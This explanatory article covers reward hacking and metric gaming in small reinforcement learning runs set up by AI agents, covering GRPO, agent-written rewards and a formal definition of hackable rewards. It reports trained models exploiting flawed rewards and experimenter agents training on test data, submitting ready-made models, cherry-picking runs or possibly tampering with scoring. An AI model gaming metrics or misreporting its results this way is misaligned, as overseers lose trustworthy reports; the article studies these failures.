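# Reward hacking and reward design in small reinforcement learning runs launched by AI agents

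## What a small reinforcement learning run is, and what the agent decides

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Language model developers use it in post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into one that follows instructions, solves problems or calls tools. For official releases, that stage takes thousands of GPU hours. A small run applies the same method to a model with a few billion parameters or fewer, and takes minutes or hours on one or a few GPUs.

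AI agents now set up small reinforcement learning runs themselves. An agent here is a language model that can write files, run commands and search the web, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Each of these runs involves two models. The experimenter is the agent that designs, launches and reports on the run. The trained model is the one whose weights change, and it is usually much smaller and weaker. The trained model receives a reward and the experimenter receives a score for its work, and either number can rise while the trained model learns nothing useful.

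### One run, step by step

Suppose the experimenter wants a small model to get better at grade-school word problems (the intended task). The algorithm needs a number for each attempt, so the experimenter writes a reward function, which can be code or a second model acting as judge. For arithmetic, it is normally a verifier, a program that extracts the final answer from the text, compares it with the known solution, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

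The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes it as the "workhorse" for improving reasoning in language models. One step goes like this:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts, here word problems, from the training data.
2. The trained model writes several answers to each prompt. Sampling involves chance, so the answers differ. One complete answer is a rollout, and the rollouts on one prompt form a group.
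3. The reward function scores every rollout.
4. GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of its group. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. The optimizer changes the weights, so that the tokens (word fragments) of rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

The updated model then answers the next batch, and this repeats until the experimenter stops the run or it reaches a step limit. The run in *DeepSeekMath* trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions from a set of about 144,000, sampling 64 rollouts per question. PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, typically trains a second network of comparable size to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward of the rollouts for the same question, which saves memory and helps a run fit on a single GPU.

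For a rollout with reward $r_i$ in a group with mean reward $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Take a group of eight in which one rollout gets the answer right and earns 1, and seven earn 0. The mean is 0.125. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.875; an eighth of that is 0.109, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.331. The success therefore has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure has −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. (This follows the form in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which divides by the group size and adds a tiny constant below the line to avoid division by zero. Code that divides by seven instead of eight gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

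Every token of the successful rollout gets the same advantage, +2.65, whether the model reasoned to the answer, guessed it, or wrote something the verifier wrongly accepted. If the verifier accepted the group's only "success" by mistake, the update pushes the model hardest towards that rollout.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the reward's scale. A reward of 10 for success yields the same advantages as a reward of 1. If all eight rollouts in a group fail but one earns 0.1 for tidy formatting, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the group's only success. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training library, describes a setting that skips the division, so that the scale of the reward matters again.

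When all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens mostly on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for the model. Hugging Face's library logs the fraction of such groups during training.

Nearly every account of such runs mentions the KL penalty and LoRA adapters. The KL penalty lowers the training objective more the further the trained model's token probabilities move from those of a reference copy, usually the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* used the penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, but many later implementations drop it, and Hugging Face now sets it to zero by default because several studies found it inessential. An experimenter who accepts that default removes one of the limits on how far the model can change as it is trained to increase reward. LoRA adapters are small matrices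 added to the model. The run trains only these and leaves the original weights frozen, which saves memory.

### What the experimenter decides

The shortest training script in Hugging Face's manual specifies only a model, a reward function and a dataset. Training a model of half a billion parameters with it takes about a day on eight GPUs, so even this example is larger than many agents' runs. Other decisions are easier to overlook. Someone has to write the answer extractor, the few lines of code that find the final answer in a page of text. Someone also has to choose which problems to evaluate the trained model on, how many to use, and whether to include problems it has already trained on. They must then decide when to stop training and, after several attempts, which run and which saved copy of the weights to report as the result.

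*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a target test, one H100 graphics card and ten hours, but no starter code, data or settings. It leaves the rest to the agent, including the choice of training method. The agents mostly chose supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples and needs no reward function.

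Other toolkits fix more in advance. Nous Research gives its Hermes Agent ten tools for reinforcement learning, described in *RL Training* as they stood in April 2026. The agent lists the available environments and selects one. Each environment is a Python class that loads the dataset, builds the prompts and scores the answers. The agent can change the group size (16 by default) and the batch size (128), but not the learning rate, the size of the LoRA adapters, the maximum length of an answer or the planned 2,500 steps. Before training, it can test whether the prompts load and the scoring code returns valid rewards by having three existing models produce about 144 rollouts in total. It then starts the training with one call, which launches three processes. One coordinates the rollouts and computes advantages, one updates the weights, and one runs the environment. During the run, the agent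 can check the mean reward, the percentage correct and the evaluation accuracy at most once every 30 minutes. It can also stop the run or collect the final numbers and the weights.

Nous Research has locked the settings that a novice would most likely get wrong, but the agent can still write a new environment, including the reward function that scores answers. According to Nous Research's *Environments, Benchmarks & Data Generation*, the same kind of environment class is also used for benchmarking. An agent can therefore easily end up using the same scoring code to reward the model in training and to evaluate it.

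NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* describes a looser arrangement. Codex, running on GPT-5.5, got a rented machine with one graphics card and three files of written instructions. One file covered how to run experiments: measure a baseline first, open a separate code branch for each hypothesis, log every attempt and obey the stop rules. A first test run, including installing all the software, took 40 minutes to an hour. A person then asked Codex for a new environment in which a two-billion-parameter model counts coloured stars in an image, and later asked it to reach high accuracy on that task within five hours. Codex wrote the environment, the data generator and the evaluator, trained several versions of the model, and reported that accuracy rose from 25.0% to 96.9%.

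That figure is little evidence about reinforcement learning, because the reported gain came from supervised fine-tuning. An earlier session had tried GRPO on the star-counting task without improving accuracy. The case does show that an agent can carry out the whole loop, from an empty machine to a written result. NVIDIA leaves it to the researcher to set the goal, review milestones and decide which results are meaningful.

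### Reward hacking and metric gaming

If the verifier for the word problems gives a reward of 1 whenever the correct number appears anywhere in the answer, a trained model that ends each answer with a list of all whole numbers from 0 to 100 will get the full reward on most problems, but its arithmetic will not have improved. This is reward hacking, in which the trained model raises its reward without getting better at the intended task.

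Now suppose that the verifier is sound but the run fails to improve accuracy on the test questions. With little time left, the experimenter adds those questions to the training data, and the accuracy in its report jumps. This is metric gaming, in which the experimenter raises the score of its own work without doing the work asked for. The trained model behaved normally, since it learned the examples it was given.

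The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A stricter verifier prevents the list of numbers but not the stolen test questions. A held-out metric is a measure of the intended task that the experimenter computes separately from the reward and never trains on. It exposes the list of numbers because the reward rises while the metric stays flat. It helps against metric gaming only if the experimenter cannot train on its questions, change its code or pick the best of many results.

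One failure can also be mistaken for the other. If the experimenter reuses the loose verifier for its evaluation, the list of numbers is counted as correct again, and the experimenter reports a gain that does not exist. An experimenter that overlooked the flaw has made a mistake but has not gamed anything. If it read the rollouts, saw the lists and reported the figure anyway, the run contains both failures. The report would look the same to a reader in either case.

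The literature does not consistently distinguish reward hacking from metric gaming. Rank and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any way of raising the benchmark score other than improving the model. Their cases include agents that trained on test data and one that submitted a ready-made model instead of its own. By the definitions above, these are cases of metric gaming, since the experimenter carried them out, and most involved no reinforcement learning.

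### What changes when the run is small

Small base models often fail for reasons unrelated to the task. In the tests by Rank and colleagues, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 8.5% on a set of multiple-choice science questions where guessing would give 25%, largely because its answers did not follow the required format. Averaged over all seven tests, the untrained models scored 7.5%. With a few worked examples in the prompt and without the chat formatting, the same models scored 18.1%. A run can therefore double a score by teaching the model where to put its answer, and an experimenter who set out to teach mathematics may mistake the gain for better mathematics. The best agent in that study averaged 23.2%, only five points above the untrained models with worked examples.

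Budgets are also short, and one bad guess can use up most of them. Rank and colleagues print the log of a session in which Claude Opus 4.5 used supervised fine-tuning to train a four-billion-parameter model to write code. It began with about 203,000 examples, and after nearly six hours the training timed out at 38%. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a run, then fit in a last one with 48 minutes left. NVIDIA warns of the opposite problem, in which agents get stuck in a loop of runs with too few steps or too small a batch size to learn anything from the results.

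Evaluations tend to be small because testing takes time away from training. In the coding session, the agent measured its baseline on 20 problems, where each answer counted for five percentage points, and its later versions on 150. In the star-counting case, the held-out set had 64 images. If Codex scored both versions on that set, the last improvement it reported, from 95.3% to 96.9%, amounts to one image.

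Noise of this size does more harm when an experimenter runs many experiments, and retries are cheap. Renting an H100 for ten hours costs up to about $30, and agents in the study by Rank and colleagues left behind as many as ten numbered versions of their training script for one task. Shorter runs make many more attempts possible. The researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project gives an agent five minutes per run, which works out to about 12 experiments an hour and 100 overnight, according to Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. (Those runs train a language model from scratch and involve no reinforcement learning, but the same economics apply.) Picking the best of many noisy scores creates apparent progress even when no model has improved. If ten models all have a true accuracy of 50% and each is tested on its own 64 problems, the best score will be close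 to 60% on average.

Nobody watches most of these runs while they happen. NVIDIA expects a human researcher to easily notice when an agent is stuck in uninformative runs, which is probably true if the researcher is looking. After a night of a hundred runs, the logs may well include all of them, but in the morning the researcher reads the agent's summary of the one it chose.

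## The case for letting agents write the reward

People find reward functions hard to write, so a human-written reward may not be the safer choice for an agent that runs experiments unwatched. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal. An agent can do trial and error faster than a person and repeat it hundreds of times.

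### Writing, training, revising

Eureka is a program in which GPT-4 wrote reward code for simulated robots. It covered 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot, from four-legged walkers to pairs of five-fingered hands. Each task came with a fitness function, a score of how well a trained controller does the job. For the two-handed tasks this was simply 1 for success and 0 for failure. Such a score is often hard to train on directly, because an untrained controller almost never succeeds. The designer therefore looks for a second, more informative reward function $R$ that leads to a high fitness score $F$ once training has run its course. If $A(R)$ stands for the controller that results from training on $R$, the aim is to maximize

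$$F(A(R))$$

GPT-4 could rewrite $R$ as often as it liked but had no control over $F$. One round went like this:

1. GPT-4 read a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed, and wrote 16 candidate reward functions.
2. The program trained a controller on each candidate with PPO.
3. It scored each controller with $F$ and kept the best candidate.
4. It wrote a summary of how each component of that reward, and $F$ itself, had changed over the course of training.
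5. GPT-4 read the summary and wrote 16 revisions for the next round.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each on every task, producing 400 candidate rewards per task. GPT-4's first drafts did worse than the human-written rewards, but the revised versions did better. The final rewards beat the human ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. Generating 32 first drafts gave worse results than two rounds of 16, so the gain did not come from the number of attempts alone. When the summary shown to GPT-4 included only the fitness score and not the separate components, the average normalized score fell by 28.6% on one of the two groups of tasks.

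GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because the researchers who designed the tasks wrote the human rewards, and the PPO settings had been tuned to suit those rewards. But it also had the advantage of writing 400 versions, which few people would do. Ma and colleagues trained five new controllers on each final reward, which guards against a single lucky run.

A search of this kind can succeed even when GPT-4 reasons badly about some lines of the reward, as long as it produces enough candidates and $F$ ranks them correctly. In Ma and colleagues' sample code for a hand that turns an object, the first draft adds the distance between fingertips and object to the reward, so the hand scores higher by keeping its fingers away. The revision corrects this and adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but the penalty is largest just above the speed limit and close to zero one unit beyond it.

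*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes a less rigid version of the same loop. The agent, Claude, used the OpenCode coding environment on a machine with four graphics cards to train a simulated four-legged robot to follow a commanded velocity over rough ground. People set the direction with short instructions, such as tuning two training methods or consulting a published reference implementation. Claude read the logs, edited the reward, launched and killed runs, and proposed what to try next. The work took more than 70 experiments in 14 waves.

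In the early waves, penalties for bad posture cancelled out almost all the reward for following the command, so Claude reduced them. In the seventh wave it copied four reward terms from the reference code, including one that rewarded a diagonal gait and one that penalized uneven time in the air between steps. Its first weights were too harsh, and the resulting robots fell in every episode. Moderate penalties worked. After that, Claude mostly changed one weight at a time and then combined the changes that had helped.

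| Run | Main change | Mean reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp039 | moderate penalties, stronger gait and tracking terms | 116.3 | 0.29 |
| exp043 | higher weights on tracking the command | 168.4 | 0.27 |
| exp058 | lower gait weight, stronger height and posture penalties | 153.0 | 0.266 |
| exp063 | stronger penalty for uneven steps | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| exp066 | tracking weights raised again | 174.1 | 0.282 |

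The run with the highest reward, exp066, followed the command less accurately than the three runs above it. The reward weights are multipliers, so raising them increases the total even if the robot walks exactly as before. Khandelwal and Gupta therefore report their best result, exp063, as a velocity error of 0.263 and a survival rate (the share of episodes that ran to the time limit without a fall) of 97%. Survival rate alone would not be enough, because one of the two training methods produced robots that survived most episodes by standing still, with a velocity error above 1.4.

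The case study is weaker evidence than Eureka. It has no human comparison, and the best run was selected from dozens. Khandelwal and Gupta report that the result was reproduced five times, but the original and the last repeat agree to the final printed digit in both reward and error. That suggests they shared a random seed, in which case the repeats are little evidence of how another seed would turn out. The 0.003 difference between exp058 and exp063 could well be noise. Claude also changed the terrain partway through, replacing boxes and stair-like shapes with smoother slopes and bumps because the original terrain kept freezing the physics simulator. This was a sensible repair and let the later runs finish, but it probably also made the task easier.

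### Rewards for language models

A language model that learns to use tools needs somewhere to practise as well as a reward: a database, a set of tools, perhaps a simulated customer. Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, had agents write all of it, after first working out what the trained model could not do. The system works as follows:

1. The model attempts a set of tasks. An analysis agent reads the successes and failures and draws up a list of capabilities that the tasks require, such as reading structured records correctly.
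2. The agent goes through the attempts again and marks each capability as unnecessary, present or lacking. It keeps a capability only if it was lacking in at least 10% of the failed attempts, and if its error rate was at least 20 percentage points higher in failures than in successes.
3. For each capability it keeps, a second agent writes a practice environment with a generator of random tasks and a reward function that checks the outcome automatically.
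4. GRPO trains a separate LoRA adapter in each environment.
5. A small gate, trained last, picks one of the adapters for each token the model writes.

The comparison in step 2 filters out harmless mistakes. If the model makes a mistake as often when it succeeds as when it fails, practising the skill involved is unlikely to help.

One of the capabilities was calling tools with the right arguments. For example, when a customer asked for a refund to the credit card used for the purchase, the model sent it to a gift card listed in the same profile. In the practice environments for customer service, the reward function compares the final state of the database with a known correct state and checks that the model told the customer the right result. People wrote the second agent's prompt, which recommends graded rewards over all-or-nothing ones and includes an instruction to run a hundred trial rollouts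 before training.

Kang and colleagues measured success on two public benchmarks, so the agent-written rewards did not count towards the scores. On τ²-Bench, a set of 164 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 rose from 32.9% to 48.2%, a gain of 15.3 points, or 25 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues to fix, it rose from 26% to 41%. A stronger 27-billion-parameter model gained 9.1 and 5.2 points on the two benchmarks. The 30-billion-parameter model's τ²-Bench gain held when Kang and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness and averaged three repeats, with the score rising from 32.1% to 46.1%.

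The most favourable comparison for agent-written rewards is with GRPO on τ²-Bench itself, where the reward is the benchmark's own measure of success. With a matched training budget, the model trained this way scored 37.8% on the benchmark, lower than the model trained on an agent-written reward.

However, much of the difference came from combining several adapters. A single adapter trained in one agent-written environment reached 40.3%, solving four more tasks than training on the benchmark directly. A single adapter trained on all the environments together reached 40.9%.

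How separate the benchmark was also varies. For SWE-bench Verified, the agents diagnosed failures and built environments from a different collection of tasks. For τ²-Bench, they diagnosed failures on the benchmark's own tasks, so they knew what the model tended to get wrong there. When Kang and colleagues tried the model trained for τ²-Bench on another tool-use test, ToolSandBox, its average score rose from 0.411 to 0.482, but it solved only 20 of 129 scenarios perfectly, against 19 before training. Some of what it learned carried over, though far less than the headline figures would suggest. (These were not small runs. They used four to eight A100 graphics cards, and each adapter for the 30-billion-parameter model had about 1.6 billion parameters of its own.)

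The rewards in TRACE are programs, which works when a program can recognize a correct outcome. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model on work that has no such test. Their model, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters and can call on Codex to write code. It receives a scientific paper with one results figure blacked out and has an hour, on a seventh of a graphics card, to rerun the experiment and produce the figure. Most of the original experiments are too big to run within those limits, so Faraday has to decide how to shrink them while preserving what they were meant to show.

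For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric listing what a good replication of the figure requires. It worked from a short human-written prompt and did not see the original figure. Codex, running on GPT-5.5, then judged each rollout. It had ten minutes to inspect the code, the logs and the original figure, and it could rerun the code. It gave a score between 0 and 1 on each of five points: how closely the figure matched, whether it supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper describes, how well Faraday used its budget, and whether Faraday had acted honestly. Each judgement's score was the average of these five, and the reward was the mean of three judgements. The judge also estimated how much each turn of the rollout had contributed, and the training program scaled the advantage of that turn's tokens accordingly.

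Faraday started as the weakest system in the comparison. After training on 242 tasks from machine learning papers, it outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of those tasks. It also outscored both on 60% of 68 tasks from AI-for-science papers, which it had not trained on. Rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback, did not close the gap.

These scores all come from the rubric judge that supplied the reward. Although the test papers were new to Faraday, a model can learn to score well with a judge even on papers it has never seen, so the result depends on how well the judge reflects expert opinion. Falck and colleagues asked 20 people with or working towards a PhD to rank rollouts, and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The rubric judge agreed with people at 0.19, compared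 with 0.15 for a simpler judge without rubrics and 0.30 between two people. Two draws of the rubric judge agreed at 0.66, so it was much more consistent with itself than with people. The comparison used tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher.

In a second test, people preferred Faraday's work to that of both rivals in 29 of 41 cases. Falck and colleagues had picked cases in which Faraday already had a large advantage according to the judge, and they acknowledge that the test cannot show whether people prefer its work on average. So there is good evidence that agent-written rubrics gave a usable training signal, but only weak evidence that the trained model is better than its rivals by any other standard.

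### When the agent chooses the whole method

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner of Anthropic reported the broadest delegation so far in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a model of two to seven billion parameters and one of ten kinds of bad behaviour to train out of it. These included deception, flattering agreement with the user, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests). Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics card, and posted the score to a forum that the other agents could read.

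An agent could choose the training objective, the data and the settings, but not the test. A separate evaluator measured each behaviour with three to five public benchmarks, using examples the agents never saw. For each benchmark, it computed how much of the gap the new model had closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent could not make up for failure on one benchmark by excelling on another. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark, 60% on a second and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is zero.

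Two more safeguards were outside the agents' control. The evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues also hid one further benchmark per behaviour in files that the agents' user account had no permission to read.

On all ten behaviours, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They were also tested in Petri, a tool in which one model probes another in open-ended conversation and grades what it does. Petri is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark, which was used to select the methods. Models trained with these methods scored better in Petri than untrained ones for almost every combination of behaviour and conversation length (one,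 three or five turns).

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven behaviours that the ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues do not treat the human and agent results as directly comparable, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. They also note that picking the maximum of many noisy scores inflates the agents' figure.

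This study is only indirect evidence about reward design, because most of the agents' methods used no written reward function. Some trained the model on its own better answers, and others used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The best method for reducing deception, for example, taught the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. Deciding which answers to prefer is similar to deciding what to reward, but these results do not show how well the same agents would write reward code for GRPO.

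The check on general ability was also fairly loose. With 200 to 300 questions per test, it could only detect drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. The score for following instructions fell in all ten of the reported models, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain drops in all ten. The agents were optimizing the benchmarks they were scored on, and instruction following, which only had to stay above a threshold, declined in the process.

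### Who fixed the outer measure

Each of these projects trains a model to increase a reward and uses a separate measure to judge whether the training worked. The case for letting agents write the reward depends on who controls that separate measure.

| Study | What agents wrote | Outer measure | Who fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | reward code | fitness function of each task | designers of the robot benchmarks |
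| Khandelwal and Gupta | reward weights, terms copied from other code | velocity error and survival | people set the task; the agent changed the terrain |
| Kang and colleagues | practice environments and their rewards | τ²-Bench, SWE-bench Verified | designers of the benchmarks |
| Falck and colleagues | a rubric for each task | the same rubrics and judge, with some human rankings | people wrote the prompt for the rubrics; agents did the rest |
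| Chen and colleagues | training methods and data | public benchmarks, a hidden benchmark, Petri | the researchers |

In Eureka, TRACE and the Anthropic study, people decided what counted as success before the agents began, and the agents could not change it. Before admitting a benchmark, for example, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses by hand to check that the labels were right and that the benchmark provoked the behaviour in question. Faraday comes closest to full delegation, and its headline result is also the hardest to interpret.

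People who favor letting agents write the reward can fairly reply that measuring success is easier than writing a reward. One line of code can check whether a robot hand has turned a cup, but writing a reward that teaches the hand to turn it takes a lot of skill. Many small runs also aim at an existing benchmark, so the measure exists before the agent starts. For these runs, there is strong evidence that an agent can match or beat experts by writing rewards, training on them and keeping whichever does best on a sound outside measure, even if some of its reward code is wrong.

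The reply is less convincing where no benchmark exists, as in the previous section's star-counting task, where Codex wrote both the environment and the evaluator. Even expert-written measures can miss something. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with feedback from a person who watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to improve. The resulting gait was a little slower, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the gait from the best automatic reward. It also looked safer and more stable, which the fitness function did not measure. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they let equally capable agents optimize a single benchmark instead of several. Only the breadth of the measure had changed, but the improvement did not generalize.

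Small runs also allow less of this kind of search. Eureka could test 400 rewards per task because controllers train quickly in its simulator, and each fitness score was reasonably precise. An agent with ten hours and half-hour runs can test at most 20 rewards, and if it scores each on 64 questions, the scores are noisy enough that it may well keep the wrong reward.

None of the five studies tests an agent that writes both the reward and the evaluation and then reports on its own success with nobody checking. Chen and colleagues came closest to asking what such an agent would do. They searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating and found it in 2.4%, though a monitor had to approve the code before each run. They warn that an agent more intent on its score could pick favourable runs or tamper with the scoring.

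## The view that reward hacking comes from errors in the reward function

One explanation of reward hacking is that the experimenter's reward function was wrong from the start and the training algorithm worked as designed. The experimenter writes a function that measures something close to the intended task. It gives the right score to the attempts the experimenter imagined, but the wrong score to some others. If the model happens to produce a rollout that scores well without doing the task, the next update makes such rollouts more common.

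### When a reward is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives this idea a formal definition based on comparing policies. A policy is a rule that sets the probability of every action in every situation. A language model with fixed weights is a policy whose actions are tokens, and each training step replaces it with a slightly different one.

Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under the true reward, which captures the intended task. Let $J_2(\pi)$ be what it earns under the proxy, the reward used in training. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

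$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A move from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ looks like progress during training but makes the model worse at the task.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
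|---|---|---|
| clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The proxy ranks the first policy above the second, but the true reward ranks them the other way round, so this pair of reward functions is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no two policies are ranked in opposite orders, even though the proxy ignores the kitchen. In this house, a proxy can safely leave rooms out as long as they are not worth more together than any single room it counts.

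That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, every day. It earns 1 under both the two-room proxy and the true reward. A second robot cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. It averages 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Language models normally sample their answers during training, so they are like the robots that can act at random.

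The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every small change to its probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on the set of policies and neither is constant on it, they rank all its policies in the same order. An unhackable proxy is therefore either equivalent to the true reward or constant, and a constant proxy gives the agent nothing to learn from.

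The reason is geometric. If $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the (discounted) number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, its average total reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a)$$

Expected return is linear in the visit counts $F^\pi$. Around any policy, a flat boundary therefore separates the small changes in behaviour that raise the true reward from those that lower it. The proxy has its own flat boundary. Unless the two boundaries coincide, some small changes raise the proxy and lower the true reward. An open set of policies allows small changes in every direction, including these.

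The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the maximum reward, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action. For a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition to the original theorem. But a training run shifts probabilities by small amounts at every step rather than choosing from a short list.

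The theorem does not strictly apply to a real language model, because a few billion weights cannot produce every possible combination of token probabilities, but the wedge argument still works for small changes to the weights. To get a reward that cannot be hacked, an experimenter would have to measure the intended task exactly. This may be nearly possible for word problems if the task is only to give the right number. But if the task is to reason soundly, even a perfect answer checker is a proxy, because a lucky guess also gets a reward of 1.

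The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts even harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward, such as a policy that scores badly on the proxy but does something very good that training would never find. A hackable reward may therefore never be hacked in practice. The definition also depends heavily on which policies one compares. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to only two, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward, and proves under its assumptions that the repaired reward is not hackable with respect to those two. This narrower comparison is usually the one that matters in a small experiment, because it tests whether training made the model worse.

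### Four errors from real runs

**A reward component that does not measure the task.** A small public testbed trains Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school word problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The prompt asks for a step-by-step solution with the final answer inside a pair of tags. Each of three runs used a different reward. The table shows the share of answers with correct tags and the share whose last number was the right answer, before and after 100 training steps.

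| Reward | Correct tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| tags only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| right number anywhere in the text | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| both, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

In the first run, the model learned the tags almost completely within 20 steps, and by then its accuracy had fallen to 0.060. Someone watching only the reward would have seen a nearly perfect run. Further training could not restore accuracy, because once almost every rollout had its tags, most groups had uniform rewards, and the few remaining differences in reward had nothing to do with arithmetic.

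Each reward had only one run, so the modest gains in the other rows could partly be luck. The collapse in the first row is much harder to explain that way, since accuracy stayed at or below 0.060 in all five later evaluations. The last row shows that a reward for tags is not harmful in itself when the answer counts as well. (Whether to reward formatting at all is part of the dispute over partial credit, which comes later.)

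**A faulty answer extractor.** The reward in the second row depends on an extractor that looks for the right number anywhere in the text, including the middle of a calculation. The testbed compared it on 500 answers with an extractor that took the last number in the text and one that took only a number inside the tags. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each answer and decided what the model's final answer was. It had agreed with a person's labels on 48 of 50 answers, and the person had made the error in the other two. By its reading, 140 of the 500 answers were right.

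| Extractor | Wrong answers accepted (of 360) | Right answers rejected (of 140) |
|---|---|---|
| number anywhere | 57 | 5 |
| last number | 5 | 12 |
| number inside tags | 2 | 96 |

The loosest extractor would reward nearly one wrong answer in six. The strictest almost never rewards a wrong answer, but it rejects most of the right ones because this model often omits the tags. In a run that used the strictest extractor as its reward, measured accuracy rose from 0.100 to 0.270, and the share of answers with tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890. The share of tagged answers that were right rose from about 24% to 30%. If that share had not changed, the extra tags alone would have raised the score to about 0.21, so roughly two thirds of the apparent gain in arithmetic came from better formatting.

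The testbed results gave no sign that the most accurate extractor, which takes the last number, makes the best reward. On 50 test problems, with the model always choosing its most likely token, the model trained on the last-number reward scored 0.32, compared with 0.46 for the untrained model, 0.46 for the model trained with the loose extractor, and 0.48 for the model trained with the strict one. With sampled answers the order changed, and the last-number model came second of the three trained models. This is weak evidence that accurate extractors make bad rewards, because a difference of 0.14 on 50 problems is only seven problems, and there was a single run per extractor. The results do show that an extractor's error rate is a poor predictor of how a particular run will turn out.

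**A length target.** In *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was supposed to learn to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters. The code came almost unchanged from Hugging Face's introductory example, and the reward was a single line:

$$R = -\,|\,20 - \text{number of characters}\,|$$

The highest possible reward is 0, which any answer of exactly 20 characters earns, regardless of the post. Less than 1% of the way through the dataset, the model was filling every answer with random digits up to the 256-token limit. Each answer was 256 characters long and earned −236.

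A likely explanation is that the reward is based on characters while the limit is set in tokens. English text averages around four characters per token, so an ordinary answer that runs into the limit has about 1,000 characters and earns about −980. Qwen's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, so writing digits is an easy way for a model that never stops before the limit to use fewer characters.

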